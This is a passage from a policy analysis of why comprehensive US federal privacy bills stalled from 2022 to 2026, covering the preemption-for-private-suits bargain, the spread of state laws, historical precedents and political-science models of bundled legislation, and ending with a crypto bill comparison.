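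A second objection was that preemption would have ended California's ability to pass stronger laws as technology changed. University of Virginia School of Law's *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation* defended Pelosi's decision partly for this reason. According to Congressional Digest, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed replacing state protections with a lower federal standard.

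The bill's supporters accepted some of the criticism. Kerry called it egregious that people could not sue over violations of the data minimization rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *No state should stand in the way of privacy protections* (2022) that the bill was an important compromise even though it was "far from perfect". EPIC disagreed with the preemption clause but supported the bill because it thought the substantive rules were largely stronger than existing state laws.

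The effect on people's privacy protection varied by state. Californians kept their law, while Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana passed general privacy laws only recently, and those take effect in 2027. Many of the state laws passed since 2022 are weaker than the ADPPA on data minimization. The critics' best point is that a federal ceiling is hard to undo, which matters more when a technology is changing quickly. Still, the 48 groups were right about the delay, and most Americans would probably have had stronger rights under the ADPPA than they have now.

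### The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

After Republicans won the House in 2022, McMorris Rodgers became the committee's chair and Pallone its senior Democrat. In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell, who both represented Washington State, surprised observers with a joint draft. Lima-Strong (2024) reports in *Sen. Cantwell wants online privacy law* that critics had accused Cantwell of slowing privacy legislation for years.

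The draft contained a trade similar to the ADPPA's. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, Cantwell stressed that consumers must be able to enforce their rights, the point on which she had rejected the earlier bill. This time neither of the other two committee leaders, Pallone and Ted Cruz, co-authored the draft. Cruz had replaced Wicker as the senior Republican on the Senate committee.

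*Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. A House subcommittee approved the bill on May 23, and the full committee scheduled a markup for June 27. Some Republicans objected to the civil rights section, so McMorris Rodgers dropped it from the version she planned to put before the committee. Democrats and many of the advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

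She lost them without winning over the Republicans she needed. Cruz opposed any right for individuals to sue. Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, had reportedly warned her not to bring the bill to a markup, and it became known that the leadership would not take it up. The committee cancelled the markup. The bill never received a vote in the full committee, which had approved the ADPPA almost unanimously.

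The civil rights section had done a lot to win support for the ADPPA. Many of the 48 groups that wrote to Pelosi were civil rights organizations, such as the NAACP and the National Urban League, and the section's ban on discriminatory uses of data gave them a reason to accept the loss of state privacy laws. The section had not always divided the parties, since a House Republican staff draft from early 2022 contained a version of it. Two years later, a privacy bill could not pass the committee either with the section or without it.

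### The SECURE Data Act of 2026

House Republicans then stopped trying to write a bipartisan bill. In February 2025 Brett Guthrie, who had succeeded McMorris Rodgers as chair, and his colleagues set up an all-Republican working group led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The group's SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, appeared in April 2026 alongside a companion bill on financial data from the House Financial Services Committee.

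The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and some kinds of automated profiling. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. But the data minimization rule would tie collection to the purposes a company had disclosed, so a broadly worded privacy policy could permit almost any collection. Individuals could not sue. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, but only after giving a company 45 days to correct a violation.

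The bill would displace state laws that relate to its provisions, and courts read such wording very broadly. According to Kerry, the bill combines features of existing state laws and comes close to the weakest of them. It has no civil rights section like the ADPPA's. It bans data uses that violate federal civil rights laws but would not let the FTC enforce that ban.

At a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, Republicans and business witnesses argued that the laws of 22 states confused companies and left people in other states unprotected. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses were struggling with the differences between state laws and called the bill's model "proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

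Democrats thought the bill would take rights away. Pallone said that Maryland could no longer stop companies from selling residents' sensitive data, and that Californians would lose a tool for deleting their data from all data brokers at once. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, argued in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that weak rules combined with broad preemption were worse than no federal law. She gave the example of children's soccer leagues that make parents download an app to see the schedule. A parent who dislikes the app's terms must accept them or keep the child out of the league.

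Two Republicans also had doubts, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack wanted companies to get explicit opt-in consent before sharing people's data. Cliff Bentz doubted that online consent meant much, since he often clicked "yes" without reading the policy.

In late September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, who called the chance of a law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". No privacy bill with bipartisan support had real momentum. The SECURE Data Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

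In April, Kerry had suggested that a change of party control in the midterm elections might produce a compromise in the last weeks of this Congress. Republicans might settle for what they could get, and the president could still veto a bill that Democrats wrote on their own. Kerry was not optimistic, since similar incentives had failed to produce a law in 2022 and 2024.

### Kerry's four groups applied to the three bills

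| Issue | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation: seeing, correcting and deleting data | Included | Included | Included |
| Solvable: official enforcement | FTC and states | FTC and states | FTC and states, after 45 days to correct |
| Hard: limits on data use | What the service needs, plus listed purposes | Same approach | Purposes the company discloses |
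| Hard: civil rights | Ban on discriminatory use | Similar ban, dropped before markup | No similar ban |
| Endgame: preemption | Broad, with sixteen categories of exception | Broad, with exceptions | All laws relating to the bill |
| Endgame: private suits | Limited | Limited | None |
| Furthest stage | Waiting for a House vote | Subcommittee approval | Subcommittee hearing |

The sorting works well for the implementation issues, which have hardly been in dispute since 2019. It also helps explain how the ADPPA got as far as it did. Its negotiators had agreed on data minimization and civil rights, so both parties knew what they would get in return if Republicans accepted some private suits and Democrats gave up state laws.

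It explains the later failures less well. Kerry attributes the defeat of the 2022 and 2024 bills to preemption and private suits, but by his own account the APRA lost its Democratic supporters over civil rights, a hard issue that the House negotiators had settled two years earlier. Evidently, settled issues can reopen when the negotiators change. The SECURE Data Act also reopened data minimization, which is partly why Kerry now thinks the gaps are much wider than they were in 2020.

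The groups also describe issues and not people. In 2022 three of the four committee leaders had a deal on every issue in the table. They lacked the agreement of Cantwell, who controlled the Senate committee, and Pelosi, who controlled the House floor. (Kerry has a stake in all this, since the 2020 report he co-wrote proposed the bargain that the first two bills adopted.)

### Four explanations for the failures

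The simplest explanation is that the parties disagree about policy. This fits the 2019 bills and the SECURE Data Act, whose sponsors did not seek a compromise. It fits the ADPPA poorly, because most committee members from each party supported the same text.

The choices of a few leaders matter more for the ADPPA. Pelosi alone kept it off the House floor, and a Speaker from another state might well have allowed a vote. Kerry says influential California representatives told him they would have defied her in a vote. But Cantwell and Schumer also stood in the bill's way, so it would probably have died in the Senate even if the House had passed it.

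The leaders had the power to stop the bills, but they used it over disagreements that other members shared, so it would also be a mistake to blame their personalities. Cantwell thought the ADPPA's right to sue was too weak, while Cruz thought the APRA should not have one. Pelosi objected to losing state laws, and Republicans would not support a bill that kept them all. A concession to any of them would have lost votes elsewhere.

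The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. IAPP's *Stakeholders indicate stances on proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) reports that data brokers spent 11 percent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. The increase shows that they cared about the bill, but not that they affected its outcome. The Los Angeles Times reported that the tech industry widely supported the ADPPA, though skeptics suspected that companies mainly wanted to block California's law. But the US Chamber of Commerce firmly opposed a general right to sue.

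Lobbying seems to have had more influence on what the bills contained. Fitzgerald traces the model behind most state privacy laws to a Washington State bill that tech companies helped draft, and says that a tech lobbyist encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar one. The SECURE Data Act follows the same model. Fitzgerald opposes the Act, but Kerry also identifies the Washington bill as the template. On the ADPPA, the public officials who lobbied for California had the clearest success. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* credits their campaign with winning over Pelosi.

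The last explanation is that privacy is rarely urgent. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that Congress understandably puts the economy, immigration and national security first. This cannot fully explain the 2022 failure, because the House had more than five months between the committee vote and the end of the Congress. But it helps explain why Pelosi and Johnson faced so little political backlash for opposing the bills, because few voters would punish a Speaker for failing to schedule a privacy bill.

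Urgency may also explain a contrast within Guthrie's committee. In the same month as the SECURE Data Act hearing, he and Pallone reached their deal on the children's online safety package, which included a data broker registry similar to one in the ADPPA.

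## Preemption and the right to sue as a bargain, and why delay makes it harder

The ADPPA and the original APRA rested on an exchange in which each side conceded what the other most wanted. Companies would get one national rule in place of many state laws, and consumer groups would get strict limits on the use of data and a right to sue.

This exchange changes as states pass their own privacy laws, which make a national rule worth more to companies but also give more state officials a law to defend. California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018, and 23 states now have one.

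### What each side gives up

A company operating nationwide has to track how state laws differ in definitions, exemptions and consent rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, says these differences raise costs and wants a consistent national framework, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*.

A federal floor would do little for such a company, which would have to follow both the federal law and the stricter state laws. Meg Whitman, then the chief executive of eBay, told Congress in 2006 that a law without preemption could make matters worse. In *Preemption and Privacy*, a 2009 essay in the Yale Law Journal, the Berkeley law professor Paul Schwartz concluded from this kind of testimony that companies would probably prefer no federal law to one that deferred to stronger state laws.

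Preemption would take away the state protections consumer groups already have and their chance to win better ones later. In return, they need something the states have not given them, such as a general right to sue, which no state privacy law offered in 2022.

Trading preemption for a right to sue became necessary only when the regulated firms were national. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 let customers sue and let states pass stricter laws, and the video industry objected to neither at the joint hearing on the bill. Even Erol's, the largest chain, testified for the bill without raising preemption. Schwartz explains that most video stores then were small, one-owner businesses whose customers lived in the same state, so they had almost nothing to gain from a national rule.

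### The case for and against private suits

The main argument for private suits is that public agencies cannot enforce a privacy law alone. The FTC also handles mergers, antitrust and other consumer protection. Schwartz doubted that giving it more privacy powers would produce much more enforcement, and expected significant underenforcement without private suits.

Suits also help to keep a law current, because judges have to decide how old wording applies to new practices. Bellia (2009) argues in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law* that a statute with a private right of action may therefore develop more than one without it. She supports this by comparing two surveillance laws. The Wiretap Act lets defendants ask a court to exclude illegally obtained evidence, and the Stored Communications Act does not. Courts have developed the Wiretap Act far more.

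The main argument against private suits is that damages can bear little relation to the harm. Whitman warned of companies "brought to their knees" by class actions. Opponents later gained an example from Illinois, whose biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 or more per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that the fast-food chain could violate the law each time an employee scanned a finger. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois legislators amended the law in 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans. The case is a better argument for capping damages than for barring private suits.

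Two Supreme Court decisions have made a federal right to sue less valuable than it looks. To sue in federal court, a person needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website that had wrongly described him as wealthy, married and holding a graduate degree. The Court held that a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act was not enough by itself, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether he had suffered a concrete injury.

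*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this rule to a class action. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. By 5 votes to 4, the Court held that those 1,853 had standing to sue over the company's failure to keep accurate files, but that the other 6,332 did not, because no business had seen the false alerts in their files.

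Many privacy violations resemble those 6,332 files. A company may collect too much data, or keep it too long, without anyone being able to show harm. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules, so a statute can avoid the problem by allowing suits there. The ADPPA allowed private suits only in federal courts, which would have left some people with a right but no court to hear their claims. This made the right to sue a smaller concession by companies and made it harder for consumer groups to justify the loss of state law.

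### From one state law to 23

California's law began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill in 2018. No other state followed until 2021, when Virginia and Colorado did, according to Fazlioglu in *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*. By June 2024 there were 19 such laws. After a year with no additions, Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont brought the total to 23 in 2026. (Some counts also include Florida, whose law applies mostly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.)

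Almost none of these states copied California. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, found that 18 of the first 19 laws follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill introduced in Washington State in 2019 that never passed. California's law was hard for other states to copy because voters amended it in 2020 and regulators kept adding to it. Tech companies also promoted the Washington bill aggressively, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which in 2020 called it weaker than California's law.

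The Washington bill failed largely because legislators there could not agree on private suits. The states that borrowed its text left enforcement to their attorneys general. This weakened the federal bargain, because a company now faces many state privacy laws but few private suits under them. A bill like the ADPPA would give it uniform rules but also a new risk of private suits in every state.

The shared template also makes it cheaper to comply with the patchwork of state laws. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds "more commonalities than divergences". A firm that has built a system for deleting data on request in Virginia can use most of it in Colorado.

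The remaining differences can matter. In Virginia a company "sells" personal data only if it receives money for it, while in Colorado other valuable consideration counts too. A website that gives an advertising firm its visitors' data in exchange for free analytics software may therefore be selling data in Colorado but not in Virginia.

State privacy laws are also becoming less alike. Nine states amended theirs in 2025. From January 2027, Delaware's law will apply to companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000. It will also require those companies to investigate the third parties to whom they disclose data, a duty that no other state imposes, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

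Some of this drift comes from the ADPPA itself. After the bill failed, EPIC turned its text into a model bill for states, and Maryland adopted the data minimization rules. Many other legislators told EPIC they would rather strengthen the laws they had, so EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act* offers a second model based on Connecticut's statute. The failed bill has thus raised the standard that the next federal bill must meet to win over states like Maryland.

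### A worked example

A simple model shows how the number of state laws can first help and then hurt a deal. The figures are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a federal law would replace all state privacy laws and has a strictness score from 0 to 100, where 100 means strict duties and an unlimited right to sue.

Companies will accept any federal law that burdens them no more than the state laws it replaces. The first state law adds 20 points of burden. Each of the next four adds 8, because it differs from the earlier ones, and each law after that adds only 1, because it copies an earlier one.

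Consumer groups and state officials would accept a federal law that scored 15 points if no state had its own law. Each state law raises their minimum by 3 points, because it adds legislators, regulators and residents who would lose something from preemption.

| State laws | Least that consumer groups and state officials accept | Most that companies accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 20 | 18 to 20 |
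| 5 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 20 + 32 = 52 | 30 to 52 |
| 20 | 15 + 60 = 75 | 20 + 32 + 15 = 67 | None |

With one state law, companies have little reason to bargain. With five, they face a patchwork of laws and few officials would block a deal, so both sides would accept any score from 30 to 52. From the sixth law on, each new law raises the lowest score one side will accept by 3 points and the highest score the other will accept by 1 point. The range therefore shrinks by 2 points each time and disappears after the sixteenth law.

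The result depends heavily on how similar the later laws are. If each cost companies 3 points instead of 1, companies would accept up to 97 points with 20 state laws, and the range would be 75 to 97, as wide as with five. Delay closes the range only if new laws create opposition faster than they create compliance costs. States that copy one another therefore reduce the pressure for a federal law, while amendments like Delaware's increase it.

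The ADPPA only partly fits the model. When the House committee approved it in July 2022, five states had general privacy laws: California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut. The model would put that close to the best moment for a deal, and most of the committee did accept one. But the model treats the defenders of state law as a single group with one minimum, and California's minimum was far higher than Utah's. The Speaker was from California and could block a deal that fell short of the state's minimum, even one that most of the committee accepted.

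Counting every state equally may also exaggerate the effect of delay. Officials in a state with a weak law lose little if a stronger federal one replaces it. Kerry reports that Phil Weiser, the Colorado attorney general and the main force behind that state's law, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it was at least as protective as Colorado's. On this view, the obstacle to a federal law is the number of states with strict laws, which is growing more slowly than the total. Kerry still expects the growing number of state laws to turn more legislators and officials against a federal bill that would reduce their constituents' protection.

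### Four earlier bargains

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress treated state laws on earlier technologies. They think federal action is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. They place the "sweet spot" after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched.

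Car emissions fit this pattern well. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. They began asking for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered rules of their own. Congress authorized federal standards as a floor in 1965, and in 1967 it barred states from setting their own, except for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had. Because the strictest state could keep its law, its officials had much less reason to fight the bill.

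Nutrition labels are the closest parallel to the privacy bargain. In the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and that distant officials would not enforce them. The law Congress passed in 1990 answered both concerns by setting tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The bargain worked without an individual right to sue because state officials could enforce the law.

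Genetically modified food fits this pattern less neatly, because Congress acted before state laws had multiplied. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on such food. When it took effect in July 2016, no other state had a labeling law in force. Within a month President Obama had signed a law that barred state labeling requirements and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and that about half the states had pending bills or ballot measures. The prospect of many state laws can evidently prompt Congress to preempt, as the laws themselves can. But the supporters of labeling got little in exchange, so this is an example of quick preemption more than of a good bargain.

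The federal spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, is a harder test because Congress acted late. The Carnegie study does not discuss it. The Act set national rules for commercial email, but by then many states had passed spam laws, as Bellia notes. It displaced state laws written specifically for commercial email, except where they prohibited falsity or deception. California had just passed a much stricter law, which would have required senders to get consent in advance and allowed recipients to sue. That law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, the same day the federal law did. Under the federal law, senders could email people until they opted out, and ordinary recipients could not sue.

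CAN-SPAM suggests that the number of state laws is a poor measure of how entrenched they are. California's spam law had never been in force, so no agency had built a program around it and no residents relied on it. By contrast, the state's privacy law had been in force for more than two years when the House took up the ADPPA, and it had its own agency, whose head campaigned against the bill.

All four cases ended with a federal law, so they cannot show how often a promising moment passes without one. Breach notification was one such moment. By early 2009, 45 states had breach notification laws, and some conflicted directly. Schwartz points out that Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the breach in the notice they send, while other states require it. Congress still did not pass a general law. Companies could send a different letter to each state's residents, which was a nuisance but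 cost much less than building different cars for different states. Conflicting laws seem to force a bargain only when a company cannot cheaply comply with each one separately.

Privacy is somewhere in between, because a website can treat visitors differently by state but has to work out where they live. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *The State of Privacy* (2026) warns that the longer Congress waits, the more entrenched the fragmentation will become. If entrenchment ends the chance of a deal, the warning identifies the problem but not a solution, because urgency does not give California or Maryland a reason to accept less than they have now.

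### Schwartz and Bellia on whether to make the bargain at all

So far the question has been when Congress can strike this bargain. Schwartz and Bellia disagree about whether a broad federal standard is desirable in the first place.

Schwartz thought it would be a mistake for Congress to replace sector-by-sector privacy law with a general statute that overrode the states. States usually notice new problems first. They were the first to require breach notices, and they let identity theft victims freeze their credit reports before Congress acted. Different states could also try different rules, so lawmakers could compare the results.

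Schwartz saw a larger danger in "ossification", meaning that a law stays the same while the world it regulates changes. Schwartz's example was federal labor law, which Congress has hardly changed in decades and which also prevents states from experimenting. A general privacy law would affect every industry, so companies and privacy groups could each find enough allies to block amendments they disliked. Its assumptions about technology would then go out of date, and states could not step in.

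Schwartz did think a general law could close gaps in the existing ones. The video privacy law was written for tapes and fits online video awkwardly, and phone companies faced limits on their use of customer data that did not apply to Google. Schwartz thought it a close call whether to pass a general law that left state law alone. But companies would support only a law that preempted the states, so Congress was likely to pass that kind.

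Bellia agreed that Congress should not eliminate both state laws and sector-specific rules, but she thought Schwartz overstated how much states innovate. Many state laws on wiretapping, video rentals and drivers' records came after federal ones and copied their structure. She also did not think broad laws are especially prone to ossify. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 covers only one sector, yet Congress barely amended it until after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

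Bellia also argued that one state's law can in effect apply nationwide. California's Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in 2004, required websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. Any site with a national audience had to comply, so customers across the country bore the cost of a rule that only Californians had chosen. She concluded that Congress therefore has a legitimate reason to decide whether to step in, though it need not if it finds California's rule adequate.

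Events since 2009 support parts of both arguments. States passed general privacy laws while Congress failed to, as Schwartz would have expected. They have also kept revising those laws, which is hard to imagine Congress doing every year. But 18 of the first 19 laws started from the same template, so states have experimented much less than Schwartz's account implies. Schwartz also saw no sign that states were competing to offer businesses weaker privacy rules. EPIC now says industry lobbyists have won weak laws in several states, though Maryland's law and the recent amendments suggest the opposite.

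The evidence on ossification favors Schwartz more than Bellia. She is right that narrow laws can freeze too, but a frozen narrow law leaves states free to deal with everything outside it, whereas a frozen general law with broad preemption does not. She proposes designing the statute so that it can develop, partly through private suits. The right to sue would then be both a concession to consumer groups and one of the few ways a preemptive law could adapt without another act of Congress.

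Schwartz suggested two safeguards in case Congress preempted state privacy laws anyway. One was to let a single state with the necessary expertise keep stricter rules, as California does for car emissions, and let other states adopt them. The other was to have the preemption clause expire after ten years. Congress had already done something similar in 1996, when it barred certain kinds of state regulation of credit reporting only until 2004. As the deadline approached, lenders and credit bureaus had to bargain, and in 2003 Congress gave consumers free credit reports and new protections against identity theft. But the same law made the preemption permanent, so the industry has not faced another deadline.

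## What breadth does to a bill's chances

Trading preemption for a right to sue combines two disputes in one bill so that each side has something to gain. Political scientists disagree about whether adding subjects to a bill generally helps it pass. Theories of incrementalism and veto power imply that broad bills should usually fail, while studies of omnibus bills explain why congressional leaders keep writing them.

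### Small steps, vetoes and sudden change

Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist and political scientist, wrote the classic defense of making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He contrasted two methods. In the "root" method, officials rank their goals, list every option and choose the one that best fits the ranking. In the "branch" method, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one and revise it later. Lindblom thought the root method was impossible for complex problems because nobody can foresee all the consequences, and because people often learn how much they value one goal against another only when they face a specific choice.

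The branch method also makes agreement easier. For example, liberals and conservatives in Congress both supported extending old-age insurance without having to agree on what the welfare state was for. Liberals wanted to strengthen federal welfare programs, while conservatives wanted to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. A general privacy law is harder to agree on because members have to accept one set of principles for advertisers, retailers and data brokers.

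In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom added that a quick series of small changes can transform policy sooner than an occasional large one. US privacy law has changed in small steps, but slowly. Congress protected children under 13 in 1998 and has still not extended that protection to teenagers.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), a reply to Lindblom, that small steps work well only when current policy is broadly satisfactory and when both the problem and the available remedies change slowly. AI fits those conditions badly. But Dror's objection concerns the quality of the resulting policy and does not count against Lindblom's claim that small steps are easier to agree on.

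George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change current policy. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so change generally gets harder as veto players multiply and their preferences diverge. Tsebelis had tested this idea in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) by counting significant laws on working time and working conditions in Western Europe from 1981 to 1991. Coalitions whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer such laws. Congress works differently from a parliament, so the result is only suggestive for the United States.

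The House, the Senate and the president are veto players for every US bill, however narrow. Breadth adds informal ones, because more committee chairs have jurisdiction over part of the text. In theory, though, breadth can also help a bill pass. Suppose two leaders want opposite changes on one issue, so that no proposal on it suits both. If a bill adds a second issue that one of them cares about more than the first, each can give way on the issue that matters less to them. A bill on both issues can then pass even though a bill on either one alone would fail.

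In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a small group of specialists usually controls a policy area, and policy changes little until public attention surges and outsiders take over. Nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s, a single joint committee of Congress and a friendly agency controlled nuclear policy, and most media coverage was enthusiastic. As worries about safety grew, other committees, state regulators and courts became involved, and policy turned against the industry within a few years.

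Jones and Baumgartner found the same pattern in federal budgets in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Most programs' funding barely changes in a given year, but very large increases and cuts are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

On this account, a broad bill has poor odds in a normal year and much better ones for a short time after a shock, so sponsors need a text ready when the shock comes. The rival Senate privacy bills of 2019 came more than a year and a half after the Cambridge Analytica news. But such a period is much easier to recognize afterwards than in advance, so the theory gives sponsors little help in deciding what to draft this year.

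### How a package changes the vote

Congressional leaders often combine bills to help them pass. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), the political scientist Glen Krutz describes the typical omnibus bill as a core with wide support, to which leaders attach other proposals that would have trouble passing alone. According to Barbara Sinclair's *Unorthodox Lawmaking*, first published in 1997, a large package makes it harder for members to vote no, helps them defend their support for provisions that are unpopular at home, and can become law even when the president would veto some of its parts on their own.

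A three-member legislature shows why this can work. Each number below is what a member gains or loses if the bill passes, and members vote for any bill that leaves them better off.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | +5 | −2 | −2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Bill B | −2 | +5 | −2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Bill C | −2 | −2 | +5 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| A, B and C together | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes, 3 to 0 |

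Suppose three members each propose a bill that does more good than harm overall, but benefits only its sponsor and imposes a small loss on each of the other two. Combining the bills into one package lets every member accept two small losses in return for one large gain. The members could instead promise to vote for one another's bills, but whoever got their bill passed first could then break the promise. A single vote on the package removes that risk.

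However, Members 1 and 2 could drop bill C from the package and pass only A and B, which would give each of them +3 and leave Member 3 with −4. They have no reason to include Member 3 if a bare majority is enough. If the rules required all three to agree, Members 1 and 2 would have to keep bill C. The filibuster has a similar effect in the Senate, where sponsors usually need 60 votes, so they have to offer something to more senators.

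Bundling can also sink bills that would have passed.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill X | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| Bill Y | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| X and Y together | +2 | −2 | −2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |

A different member strongly opposes each bill. When the bills are combined, the two opponents form a majority, because Members 2 and 3 each like half of the package but dislike the other half more.

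The two tables differ mainly in how strongly members object to the parts they dislike. Sponsors of a broad bill need those members to value the rest of the bill more than they dislike those parts. The ADPPA offered civil rights rules and a limited right to sue, but for Pelosi these did not outweigh the loss of California's law.

A package can pass and still be a bad law. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that every trade can benefit the members who make it while the trades together leave all members worse off, because each trade also harms members outside it.

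### The odds of settling several disputes

A common argument against comprehensive bills is that negotiators have to settle many disputes at once. Suppose a bill raises five contested issues, and negotiators have an 80 percent chance of settling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of settling all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With two such issues, it would be 64 percent.

Independence is the weak assumption, because the same few people negotiate every issue and success on one is usually evidence about the others. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the leaders really want a deal and settle each issue with probability 0.95, and a 20 percent chance that they do not and settle each with probability 0.2. The chance of settling any single issue is still 80 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of settling all five rises to about 62 percent, almost twice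 the figure under independence.

Linking issues can also raise the odds by letting negotiators offer a concession on one dispute to settle another. But it can lower them when a concession that wins over one side drives away the other, because success on one issue then makes failure on the next more likely. In the extreme case, each of the five issues could have an 80 percent chance of being settled while the chance of settling all five was zero. The privacy negotiators faced a version of this problem, because any preemption clause weak enough for California risked losing Republicans.

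The arithmetic therefore supports the more limited claim that adding an issue to a bill lowers its chances if the issue brings in new opponents and gives the existing ones nothing they want. Leaving issues out helps only if they are the ones people are fighting about.

### How often bills pass alone and in packages

Few bills of any kind become law. Members of the 2023–2025 Congress introduced more than 16,000, and 274 of them, less than 2 percent, were enacted.

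That count misses bills that pass inside other bills. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson looked for these "hitchhikers" by comparing the text of bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 with the text of enacted laws. They treated a bill as successful if its contents appeared in another bill that became law. More Senate bills became law as parts of House bills than on their own. Counting hitchhikers also made lawmaking look less partisan and less dominated by senior members.

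Must-pass bills reliably pass, but often late. Congress has enacted a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, but since 1977 it has finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four fiscal years. Every highway law since 1991 has also needed temporary extensions before its successor passed, according to a summary of Congressional Research Service reports by Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Support for the final bill varies too. The House passed the 2015 highway law by 359 to 65 and the 2021 law by only 228 to 206.

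These figures are a weaker guide to a given proposal's chances than they seem. A defense bill's record applies to the bill as a whole, and leaders can remove any provision before the final vote. The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act got it into a spending deal that then collapsed, and senators removed the AI moratorium from a budget bill that became law. Leaders also choose what to attach. If they favor proposals that the responsible chairs have already consented to, attached proposals would do well even if attachment added nothing to their chances. A reporting requirement is also much easier to add quietly than a rule that displaces state law.

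### A narrow crypto law and a stalled broad one

Cryptocurrency legislation offers a close comparison, because one Congress considered a narrow bill and a broad one at almost the same time.

The narrow bill, the GENIUS Act, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish monthly reports on their reserves. States may supervise smaller issuers if their rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 in June 2025, the House passed it 308 to 122 in July, and President Trump signed it the next day.

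The broad bill, the CLARITY Act, would set rules for crypto markets in general, including which federal agency oversees which kind of token. The House passed it 294 to 134 on the same day it passed the GENIUS Act. According to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*, a predecessor passed the House 279 to 136 in May 2024, with 71 Democrats in favor, but did not advance in the Senate.

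The Senate then took more than a year to get it to the floor. Two committees had to write versions because tokens can resemble either securities, which the Banking Committee handles, or commodities, which the Agriculture Committee handles. The Agriculture Committee approved its text in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that the bill faced "uncertain odds" in the full Senate. The Banking Committee followed in May, after negotiations between the parties that its *What They Are Saying* (2026) describes as lasting nearly a year. Senate Republicans published a merged text on July 22, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

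On September 15, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to move forward with the Clarity Act, which needed 60 votes to advance. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) points out that the vote was on cloture for the motion to proceed, so senators never reached the bill itself.

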